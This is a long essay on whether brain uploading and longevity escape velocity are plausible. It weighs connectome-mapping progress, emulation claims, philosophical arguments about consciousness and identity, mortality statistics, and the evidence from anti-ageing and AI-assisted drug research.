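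The next adult animal wasn't mapped until 2024, when the FlyWire consortium completed a map of a female fruit fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts where neurons signal to each other. Newer maps add the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* covers one that appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that a map of a male fly has over 166,000 neurons.

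In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. The largest dense map of mouse brain, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded activity in tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched images, so the map connects structure to activity in the same animal, which is very rare. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 neurons, but people have fully checked only 104 of them.

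### From fly to mouse to human

| Animal | Neurons | Images of the whole brain | Largest map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 4 to 12 terabytes (whole body) | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | About 100 terabytes | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500,000 to 1 million terabytes | 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | Less than 0.0001 percent of the brain |

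A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The best compression methods reduce the storage needed for brain images by up to 128 times, but even then, the images of one human brain would fill about 20 million terabytes.

Cost is a bigger obstacle than storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping and checking one neuron cost $16,500 for the worm and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping and checking a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and a human brain $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking a mouse map by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years.

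*Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the survey's authors, argues that a mouse brain could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million. The plan relies on three recent advances: a gel that swells tissue to twenty times its normal size so that cheaper light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that does most of the checking. At the same cost per neuron, about $1.40, a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion. Nobody has yet tested this projection on a whole mouse, but its author is a former sceptic who found brain emulation absurd in 2023.

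Forecasts based on this record vary widely. Between the worm map and the fly map, the number of neurons mapped grew about 460-fold in 38 years, doubling every 4.3 years. At that pace, a human map would arrive around 2107. If somebody finished a mouse map in 2031 and the faster pace from fly to mouse continued, a human map could follow around 2039. Each date is extrapolated from only two data points, so neither deserves much confidence, and both are for the map alone.

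### Turning the images into a model

A connectome shows which neurons touch and at how many points. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a connectome does not show how strong the signal is at each contact, how learning changes the contact, or what happens when the nervous system is flooded with a chemical such as octopamine, which works on flies somewhat as adrenaline works on people.

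Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps with simple assumptions in their 2024 model of the fly brain. Each model neuron adds up incoming current, some of which leaks away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The researchers set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. To decide whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, they used a machine-learning program's prediction of the chemical released there. Nobody can measure the threshold and timing of every neuron, so they gave all the neurons the same values.

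When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the tube a fly eats through. The model also predicted that activating certain neurons along the way would trigger the same movement without any sugar. When they tested such predictions by activating the neurons in living flies with light, some held and others failed. These results are good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about simple reflexes.

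Work on the worm has been less encouraging. Researchers have had the wiring of its 302 neurons for forty years, and a laptop can easily run that many model neurons, but nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl but cannot learn or find its way by smell and temperature. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model published in 2024, zigzags realistically towards a chemical, but it includes only 136 neurons, and its builders adjusted the connection strengths until the activity looked right.

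A map of the worm's wiring does not fully show how its neurons communicate. Francesco Randi and colleagues found that signals in the worm's head often took routes the wiring did not predict. They activated neurons with light and measured the effects on others across 23,433 pairs. Many neurons communicate by releasing small proteins that drift to cells the neurons do not touch. Up to half of the synaptic connections also differ between worms of the same age and sex.

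Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Based on the trend in their errors, they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict roughly two minutes.

The worm could be an unusually hard case, because it depends heavily on drifting chemicals and few of its neurons fire the sharp pulses that ours do. But work on the fly has similar problems. *FlyHack* (2026) tested a well-known model of fly vision and concluded that the behaviours it examined "do not isolate an effect of wiring". Such a model may behave correctly because of its training or other choices its builders made, rather than its wiring.

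The science writer Adam Becker makes a broader objection in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that the brain is not a computer in the sense uploading needs, because it is a living organ that works together with the rest of the body. If he means that hormones, the gut and the senses shape thought, an emulation could include them too. That would add work but not make uploading impossible. If he means that no computation could reproduce what living tissue does, he needs evidence of a brain process that computers cannot model, and nobody has found one.

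Sandberg and Bostrom make a good case that a model of a brain doesn't need perfect detail. Brains are noisy and still work, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would behave in a way the original might have behaved. But nobody knows which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out in worms, flies and larval zebrafish, by measuring wiring, molecules and activity in the same animal and learning to predict the activity from the wiring and molecules. Researchers could then apply the resulting rules to mammals, whose neurons they cannot all record. This is a sensible programme, but it has not yet produced an accurate emulation of any animal, and rules learned from a fly might not hold for a person.

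### Running the model in a body

Computing power is the smallest obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 100 trillion operations a second, which a single leading chip can manage, though it would also take several times that chip's memory. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a supercomputer simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. But the simulation is not a copy of any person's brain, because its large-scale wiring comes from a type of scan that shows bundles of fibres and cannot pick out single connections. The simulated connections also cannot change, so it could not form a lasting memory.

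The best-known claim to have uploaded an animal came in March 2026 from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. It released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Its engineers connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body. Touching virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The system then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts their activity into orders such as "turn" or "groom". The body carries out the order for another 15 milliseconds, and the loop repeats. Eon admits it chose some of these conversions by hand, and that the visual activity in the video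 is largely decorative.

The body could already walk, because its controllers had learned by imitating real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command into coordinated steps, and Eon's fly has none of them. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The video therefore cannot show whether the brain model is doing anything lifelike.

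Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, demonstrated the point with an experiment. Her team connected the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained the link between them until the fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, who now works at Eon, acknowledged to the magazine that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

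The reviewers of Brunton's paper, *The digital sphinx*, agreed that she was right to challenge the claim but criticised her for not testing whether a random network would do as well. One noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might help a fly to walk. Her experiment is therefore stronger evidence that walking is a poor test than that the wiring contributes nothing.

Later demonstrations have not changed this assessment. After the male fly's map came out, hobbyists used it to play video games, including Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code he could find and concluded that most demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and failed on others. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation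 of a fruit fly*. That is well before anyone expects to have a map of a mouse brain.

### Would the copy be conscious?

Even if all three stages worked, the philosopher John Searle argued, running the right program would not produce a mind. In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle held that a computer does nothing more than he does. Searle applied the argument to brain emulation too. If the man opened and closed water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons, there would still be no understanding. Searle also argued that simulating a brain does not produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

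The comparison between a simulated brain and a simulated storm works only if consciousness is more like wetness, which a simulated storm lacks, than like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really performs. Searle thought that brains cause consciousness through their biology, as stomachs cause digestion, but he could not say which biological property produces consciousness.

David Chalmers defends the opposite view with his "fading qualia" argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, because the remaining neurons get the same signals as before. If the finished brain has no experience, the experience either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually.

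It would be strange if replacing one neuron out of 86 billion made experience vanish. But if experience faded gradually, then halfway through the replacement the patient would look at a ripe tomato, see a dull pink, and sincerely insist that it was bright red. He would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet be completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would not fade.

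Searle had imagined a similar operation and thought the patient might feel himself going blind while he heard his own voice say that he could see perfectly well. Chalmers answers that if every signal in the brain is the same as before, there is nothing to produce a new thought, including the horrified thought that he is going blind.

That is a strong answer to Searle's version, but consciousness could still fade without the patient feeling any horror. Some people blinded by a stroke sincerely deny that they are blind. Their brains are damaged, while Chalmers's patient functions normally, but their denials show that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers accepts that fading involves no contradiction, so his argument makes it plausible that a copy would be conscious but does not prove it.

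The argument also applies only to copies that preserve the brain's workings in fine detail. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Andregg has said his company believes its fly is conscious in a limited way. Chalmers's reasoning does not support that belief, because every neuron in the model follows the same crude rule, unlike a real fly's neurons.

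### Would the copy be you?

A conscious copy with all of a person's memories might still be somebody else. A columnist wrote in Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro ¿La copia serías tú?* that the copy could wake up convinced it was the person who died. That conviction wouldn't settle whether it was the same person, because any good copy would have it.

The duplicate problem is a reason to doubt that uploading would move a person into a computer. Suppose a scanner copies a woman's brain without harming it, and a computer starts running the copy. She is still in her own body, where she will grow old and die, so she has not moved. Killing her a minute after the scan would not move her into the computer either. A destructive scan gives the computer exactly the same data and differs only in killing her sooner, so it is hard to see how it could move her. The everyday meaning of "upload"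 also suggests copying, since uploading a photo leaves the original on the phone.

A common reply is that people consist of their memories, character and plans, and survive wherever those continue. But the copy and the woman who stood up both have them, and they cannot both be the woman who sat down. If they were, they would be the same person, yet one could die while the other lived. Robert Nozick suggested that a person is whichever candidate continues her most closely, so the copy would be her only if the original died. Her survival could then depend on events elsewhere, such as whether someone in another room had switched off the machine running the copy.

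In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that a person's identity cannot divide and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined a surgeon transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, and supposed that both people who wake up have the man's memories and character. They cannot both be him, but his fate is hardly as bad as death, since he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit thought we should care instead about psychological continuity, which can hold between one person and two successors.

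Parfit also considered a traveller whose replica is already alive on Mars while the original, injured by the scanner, has a few days to live. He thought the traveller's situation was about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in the traveller's place would probably be terrified, but Parfit argued that their fear rests on a mistaken belief in some deep fact about who they are, beyond the facts about their bodies and minds.

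Parfit's case against that further fact is strong, but it does not determine what people should want. Someone who hopes that her projects will continue and her children will have a mother could reasonably regard the copy as success, while someone who wants her current stream of experience to go on has no reason to think that it would. Testing the copy's behaviour cannot decide between these two views.

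### Moravec's gradual replacement

Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a program one layer at a time, so that there would be no moment of death. (The popular version replaces one neuron at a time.) The surgeon rests a hand covered in microscopic sensors on the exposed brain and records the signals passing through the top layer. It then corrects the program for that layer until the outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

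The patient uses a button to compare the program with the tissue it will replace. While she holds the button down, electrodes override the tissue and send the program's signals to the rest of her brain. The surgeon makes the connection permanent only when she is satisfied, so the tissue it then removes no longer affects anything. After the surgeon removes the last layer, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and the surgeon connects the program to a new body of the patient's choice.

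The button can show the patient that the program is faulty, but not whether the program has experience of its own. The surgeon has already adjusted the program until it sends the rest of her brain the same signals as the tissue does. The parts of her brain that would detect a change therefore respond the same way whichever is connected, and she will report that everything feels normal even if the program has no experience.

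The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who criticised Chalmers's treatment of uploading in 2012, holds that consciousness depends on the biology of neurons as well as on what they do. If he is right, gradual replacement would remove the patient's experience without changing what she reports, so she could not warn anyone. Chalmers would call this fading qualia and find it incredible, but he and Prinz disagree about what neurons contribute, and replacing them slowly would not settle that.

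Small steps can add up to a complete change even if no step looks decisive. The usual argument for replacing a brain gradually overlooks this. It holds that nobody stops being herself by losing one neuron, so she cannot stop at any later step either. Philosophers have known since antiquity that this kind of reasoning is flawed. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, a single grain would be a heap. Parfit described a range of possible operations, each replacing slightly more of a man's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. The man plainly survives the smallest replacement but not the largest, and there is no sharp line between the operations he survives and those he doesn't.

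A better argument is that the operation resembles ordinary life, in which the body replaces most of the molecules in a brain over the years and the person survives. So survival cannot require keeping the same matter. But the body replaces molecules with others of the same kind, inside living cells that keep working, so the comparison applies to a change of material only if the kind of material does not matter.

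Replacing the brain gradually doesn't reliably prevent duplicates either. The surgeon could run the finished program on two computers, or keep the tissue from each layer alive and put the old brain back together. Thomas Hobbes raised the same puzzle in the seventeenth century about a ship whose owner replaces every plank while somebody else saves the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them.

The speed of gradual replacement is a further difficulty. Replacing one neuron a second would take about 2,700 years, and finishing within ten years would mean replacing some 270 a second. If ten years is slow enough to preserve a person, it is hard to explain why an hour is too fast, or even a tenth of a second, which is in effect a destructive scan. Sudden uploading should be as good as gradual uploading if the brain's functions are all that matters. If something else matters too, gradual replacement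 also loses it and makes the loss harder to see.

The one thing a gradual transfer does preserve is an unbroken stream of apparently normal experience, which people may reasonably prefer for their own comfort. Survival seems unlikely to depend on it, because general anaesthesia breaks the stream and patients still wake up as themselves.

Moravec's procedure would also be harder than a destructive scan. The scan works on dead tissue and can take years, but Moravec's surgeon must record every neuron in a layer while the patient is awake. Nobody has recorded over 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, but they see no comparable physical barrier to mapping a dead one.

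## Could medicine extend life faster than people age?

Someone who predicts longer lives may mean that the average life will get longer, that the longest lives will, or that lifespan will have no fixed limit. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from about 49 years in 1900 to 77 in 2000, largely because far fewer children died. Preventing childhood deaths raises the average without extending the longest lives, and the record lifespan is still that of Jeanne Calment, a French woman who died in 1997 at 122. An indefinite lifespan, which Kurzweil predicts, would require a person's risk of dying to stop rising with age.

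Even then, people would die. If their risk of death stayed at 0.1 percent a year, they would live another 1,000 years on average (1 divided by 0.001). Half would be dead after about 690 years, and roughly one in 22,000 would live another 10,000 years. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) did the same calculation with Swiss death rates in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*. If people kept the risk of a 30-year-old forever, half would still be alive after 1,759 years. Half would be alive after 10,395 years with the risk of an 8-year-old, the safest age, and after one year with the risk of a 110-year-old.

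### What escape velocity demands

Among adults, the risk of death rises steeply and very regularly with age. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed this to the Royal Society in 1825, in a paper that Kirkwood (2015) discusses in *Deciphering death*. Gompertz's law, under which the risk doubles at a regular interval, still fits most of adult life. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives a doubling time of about eight years, and the figures for American men in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* imply 8.2 years. At that rate, a yearly risk of 0.5 percent at 54 becomes about 1 percent at 62, 2 percent at 70, 4 percent at 78 and 8 percent at 86.

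Even large medical advances would extend life only modestly, because an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. If doctors halved the risk of death at every age, a 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer. Halving it again would add another eight years. Adding 80 years this way would take ten halvings, which means cutting the risk to about a thousandth of its present level.

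Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least one year per calendar year. Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, called it "actuarial escape velocity". *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) compares an ageing person to someone who has jumped off a cliff wearing a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the jumper away from the ground.

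Gompertz's law shows how strong the jet must be. Let m be a person's yearly risk of death, m0 the risk today and t the number of years from now. Ageing raises the risk at a rate β, and medical progress lowers the risk at every age at a rate ρ:

m(t) = m0·e^((β − ρ)t)

The risk stays constant only if ρ equals β. When risk doubles every eight years, it rises by about 9.05 percent with each birthday. To cancel that, the risk at every adult age must fall by 8.3 percent each year (1 − 1/1.0905). De Grey rounds this to 10 percent.

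| Yearly fall in death risk at every age | What happens to one person's risk over time |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 8 years |
| 0.7% | Doubles every 8.7 years |
| 1.5% | Doubles every 9.7 years |
| 2.4% | Doubles every 11 years |
| 5% | Doubles every 20 years |
| 8.3% | Stays constant |
| 10% | Halves every 37 years |

Recent progress in rich countries belongs near the top of this table. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, analysed deaths in 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. The fastest fall in death rates they report for any age group and decade was 2.4 percent a year, among men aged 35 to 54 in the 2010s. The slowest was 0.7 percent, among women aged 55 to 74 in the same decade. *Mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 Pandemic* puts the longer-run decline in Western countries at about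 1 to 2 percent a year. Escape velocity would therefore require death rates to fall three to twelve times as fast as they recently have in Europe, at all adult ages at once and without a pause.

At escape velocity, life expectancy would grow by 365 days a year. During the 2010s, it grew in the European regions by an average of 65 days a year for men and 40 for women.

De Grey expects the risk of death to fall in steps. He argues that a first generation of treatments might add 30 percent to healthy life, or about 20 years, and that researchers could use those years to develop a second generation. By Gompertz's law, an extra 20 years requires cutting the risk of death at every age by about 82 percent. If a new generation of treatments did that every 20 years, the risk would fall by an average of 8.3 percent a year. Slow progress before the first treatment arrives neither rules this out nor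 supports it.

### Who would escape, and when

Reaching escape velocity would still leave old people with a high risk of death, because their risk would stop rising only at the level it had already reached. An 86-year-old whose risk stayed at 8 percent a year could expect to live another 12 or 13 years. Older people would need the faster fall in risk that de Grey had in mind. The last column of this table assumes that the risk at every age falls by 10 percent a year forever, and ignores accidents, which treatments for ageing would not prevent.

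| Age now | Yearly risk now | Average remaining life if the risk stays constant | Chance of never dying of ageing if risks fall 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.5% | 200 years | 77% |
| 70 | 2% | 50 years | 34% |
| 86 | 8% | 12.5 years | 1% |

The steep drop in the last column is the basis for de Grey's most quoted claim, that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The claim assumes a 10 percent fall that never ends, so it is not evidence that such a fall is likely.

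In 2004 de Grey thought effective human treatments were at least 25 years away and might take 100. In 2021 he gave even odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036. Kurzweil told the Guardian in 2024 that he expected it in the early 2030s.

One of de Grey's forecasts is already due. He saw a high probability that, with about $100 million a year in funding, researchers could within ten years triple the remaining lifespan of mice that were already two-thirds of the way through a normal life. A mouse that would normally live three years would start treatment at two and die at five. Nobody had done this by 2014, and no published result since comes close. But funding never reached that level, so the forecast is hard to judge.

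### Are the gains running out?

S. Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that life expectancy in rich countries is approaching a plateau. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he recounts how he and his colleagues calculated that curing cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, and curing heart disease about four and a half. Curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy to about 90.

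Gompertz's law predicts these figures. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in many rich countries. Removing a quarter of the risk of death at every age shifts the mortality curve later by only a little over three years. Ageing raises the risk of nearly every disease at once, so people saved from cancer at 75 soon face a high risk of dying from something else.

In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues checked the prediction against three decades of data from ten long-lived populations and found that the rise in life expectancy had slowed. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, they estimated that at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men would survive to 100, and concluded that radical life extension this century was implausible unless medicine could slow ageing itself. Cardona and Bishai (2018) found a similar slowdown in *The slowing pace of life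 expectancy gains since 1950*, with the healthiest countries gaining 4.8 years of life expectancy in the 1950s but only 2.4 in the 2000s.

Bonnet and colleagues interpret the European data more hopefully. Most of the slowdown since 2005 happened in regions that were already behind. In the leading tenth of regions, life expectancy still rose by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women in the 2010s, only slightly less than in the 1990s. If life expectancy had a ceiling, these regions should have reached it first.

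That argument is reasonable, but the leading regions change from year to year. Western inner London rose from 132nd place in male life expectancy in 2005 to first in 2019. Some of that rise may come from healthy, well-paid people moving there, which would raise the area's life expectancy without anybody living longer. Progress also slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) groups people by year of birth, which gives a truer measure of how long they live. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The paper uses six methods to forecast deaths among people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. All six predicted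 slower gains, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and that none of these generations would live to 100 on average.

When tested on people born between 1919 and 1938, some of the methods underestimated lifespans, but by too little to explain the whole slowdown. Doubling the forecast rate of medical progress did not restore the earlier pace.

This is weaker evidence against escape velocity than it looks. In Switzerland, which the researchers examined in detail, 54 percent of the slowdown came from children under five, whose death rates are now so low that they can hardly fall further. Only 5 percent came from people over 60. Escape velocity depends on adults living longer, and the gains from longer survival in old age stayed roughly the same. The study does refute the popular idea that the past century's rise in lifespan need only continue, since much of that rise came from a one-time reduction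 in child deaths.

In a further reply from advocates of life extension, Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024) argues that past trends are a poor guide to treatments aimed at the causes of ageing, because the medical industry has treated only the symptoms. Olshansky largely agrees. He thinks ageing is "inherently modifiable", sees many possible ways to slow it, and wants more money for the research. His data show that curing one disease after another will not produce very long lives, but they don't show whether treating ageing would.

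### Is there a maximum lifespan?

If human lifespan had a fixed limit, better medicine could help more people reach it but never exceed it. In 2016 the geneticist Jan Vijg and two colleagues claimed to have found signs of such a limit, because the age of the oldest person to die each year had stopped rising in the 1990s. Statisticians objected to their methods. In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) reanalysed carefully checked records of people who had lived past 105. They found that the risk of death seems to stop rising at about 109, and that any limit lies well beyond Jeanne Calment's record of 122 years. Their best estimates usually implied no limit, and the lower ends of their confidence intervals were around 130.

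The yearly risk of death is still high when it stops rising. At 110, people have roughly an even chance of dying within a year. At that rate, a 110-year-old has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130, and very few people ever reach 110. In *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) make this point in their own defence, arguing that the chance of living far past 120 is so small that it works as a limit, whether or not it is exactly zero.

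The statisticians have good evidence against a fixed limit on human lifespan, but Vijg's group is still right that hardly anyone will pass 120 without new treatments.

The records may also be unreliable. *Red zones* describes work by Saul Newman, who found that when American states introduced birth certificates, the number of people recorded as reaching 110 fell by 80 percent. That suggests many of the earlier cases were mistakes or frauds. False ages could also make the risk of death appear to level off, because a 95-year-old man recorded as 110 is much less likely to die than a real 110-year-old. Belzile and colleagues used only records that had passed individual checks, but Newman doubts some of those too.

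The dispute matters less to Kurzweil's prediction than its prominence suggests. It concerns how people die when nobody has treated their ageing.

Efimov and colleagues modelled how long people would live if medicine cured every cause of ageing except mutations in the DNA of ordinary body cells. These mutations build up throughout life, and nobody knows how to reverse them. In the model, the liver could keep working for thousands of years because it replaces its dead cells. The brain and heart mostly cannot replace theirs, so they limit lifespan. The model's estimates of median lifespan range from 146 to 194 years.

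The range depends on rough estimates, including how often a mutation kills a cell and how many cells an organ can lose. The model also leaves out uploading, as well as massive cell replacement, which might remove the bottleneck. Still, it illustrates how medicine could double lifespan without removing the limit. Slowing ageing would also leave a limit. If a treatment halved the speed of ageing from the age of 30, the next 50 years' worth of ageing would take 100 years, and the patient would reach the condition of today's 80-year-olds at 130. But the risk of death would keep doubling, every 16 years instead of every eight. To remove the limit, medicine would have to repair damage as fast as it builds up, which is what de Grey proposes.

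### What works in animals

Researchers can already make animals live longer. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts how the field grew quickly after they found that silencing a single gene could nearly double a worm's lifespan. The results in mammals are smaller. The best mouse evidence on drugs comes from the Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US National Institute on Aging, in which three laboratories independently test the same drug. Its clearest success is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to prevent organ rejection.

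| Animal | Treatment | Effect on lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Silencing one gene | Nearly doubled |
| Mouse | Inherited lack of growth hormone | About 50% longer or more |
| Mouse | High-dose rapamycin from 9 months of age | 23% longer in males, 26% in females |
| Labrador | A quarter less food from puppyhood | About 16% longer (1.8 years) |
| Rhesus monkey | About 30% less food | Longer in one study, unchanged in another |

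The percentage gains in lifespan are generally smaller in longer-lived species, though the treatments differ too much for an exact comparison. De Grey himself expects this pattern, because the body's response to hunger helps an animal survive a famine, and a famine lasts as long for a human as for a mouse. He therefore expects drugs that imitate hunger to add roughly the same number of months in each species. A few extra months are a large share of a mouse's life but a negligible share of a person's.

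There is also evidence from a natural experiment that the mouse results may not apply directly to people. Villagers in Ecuador with Laron syndrome do not respond to growth hormone, much like some of the longest-lived mice. They rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they do not seem to live longer than their relatives.

### Drugs against ageing in people

No drug has yet lengthened human life by slowing ageing, and few trials have been designed to find out whether one can. In 2014, a drug related to rapamycin improved older volunteers' response to flu vaccine by about 20 percent, but a similar treatment did not prevent respiratory illness in a large 2019 trial. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 people completed 48 weeks on rapamycin or a placebo. Rapamycin did not significantly reduce deep belly fat, the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported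 less pain. These results are reasons to keep testing rapamycin, but a trial this small and short could not show whether it extends life.

The most ambitious plan is TAME, a six-year trial of the diabetes drug metformin in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. It would measure how long people stay free of several diseases of old age. Researchers proposed it in the mid-2010s and spent the following decade looking for the money. No company can make much profit from metformin because it is a cheap old drug, so the delay reflects a lack of funding more than a lack of scientific ideas.

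The weight-loss drug semaglutide cut deaths by 19 percent over about three years in a 2023 trial of 17,604 overweight people with heart disease. By Gompertz's law, a lasting cut of that size at every age would add about two and a half years of life. That would be an excellent result for one drug, but medicine would need another like it every two and a half years to reach escape velocity.

### Making old cells young

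Partial reprogramming is closer to what de Grey wanted, because it aims to reverse changes that have already happened. Every cell in the body carries essentially the same DNA, but a skin cell and a neuron switch on different genes. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and a colleague found that switching on four genes returns an adult cell to a state like that of an embryonic stem cell. In partial reprogramming, researchers stop this process early, hoping that the cell will become younger without changing type.

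A 2024 experiment tested the method on mice 124 weeks old, which is very old for a mouse. Those that received three of the genes lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The reported gain of 109 percent is accurate for remaining life, but total lifespan increased by only about 7 percent.

The first human trial has begun. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that the Boston company Life Biosciences announced on 9 June that it had treated its first patient. The treatment, ER-100, uses a harmless virus to carry the same three genes into neurons at the back of the eye, where the company hopes they will repair an optic nerve damaged by glaucoma. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports that the company left out Yamanaka's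 fourth gene because of its link to cancer, and that it plans to enroll 18 participants.

Husain's *It finally happened* calls this an anti-ageing gene therapy, but the trial tests whether a treatment for eye disease is safe. By late 2026, the human evidence can include only a few months of results from a few eyes. The company chose the eye partly because a mistake there is unlikely to kill anyone. Matt Kaeberlein, a biologist of ageing who is not part of the trial, told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high".

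Treating a whole body would be much harder. Different tissues probably need different doses, and a dose that rejuvenates one tissue might turn cells in another cancerous. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, which a cancer biologist co-wrote, expresses doubt that anyone could inhibit ageing throughout such a complex body without serious side effects. Life Biosciences says it hopes to rejuvenate the whole body some day but is not working on it now.

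These timetables are a serious problem for Kurzweil's date. A drug typically takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval. Treatments that could bring escape velocity in the early 2030s should already be well into human trials, but nothing now in trials has shown effects anywhere near large enough.

### What AI can speed up

Kurzweil expects AI to change that timetable and points to neural networks that already simulate parts of biology. One example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

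AI has also contributed directly to research on ageing. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced over fifty times as much of the markers that show reprogramming is under way as the originals did. The protein design is impressive, but more powerful reprogramming is not necessarily safer, and both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

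The drug rentosertib has taken longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new target for treating a deadly lung disease and to design a molecule for it, which took about 18 months. Human trials began in 2021, and in 2025 the company published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity improved on the highest dose and fell slightly on the placebo, but larger trials were still needed.

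AI has not yet made drugs much more likely to work. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of molecules discovered with AI passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That rate is higher than usual. About 40 percent passed the next stage, which tests whether the drug helps patients, much the same as for other drugs. The sample was small, but the results suggest that AI is better at designing molecules than at identifying which biological target matters.

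Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that experiments take time, but in an October 2024 essay he predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological research into five to ten. He wrote that human lifespan might double to about 150 and that people alive today might then reach escape velocity, though there was no guarantee that biology would allow it.

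His best argument is that many trials have to be large and long because the drugs barely work. In a trial with 1,500 people on a drug and 1,500 on a placebo, all with a 2 percent yearly risk of death before treatment, about 30 people on the placebo will die in the first year. If the drug cuts the risk by a tenth, about 27 people taking it will die, and nobody could tell that difference from luck. If it halves the risk, about 15 will die, and the researchers will have strong evidence within a year. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, received emergency approval less than eleven months after the virus's genome was published.

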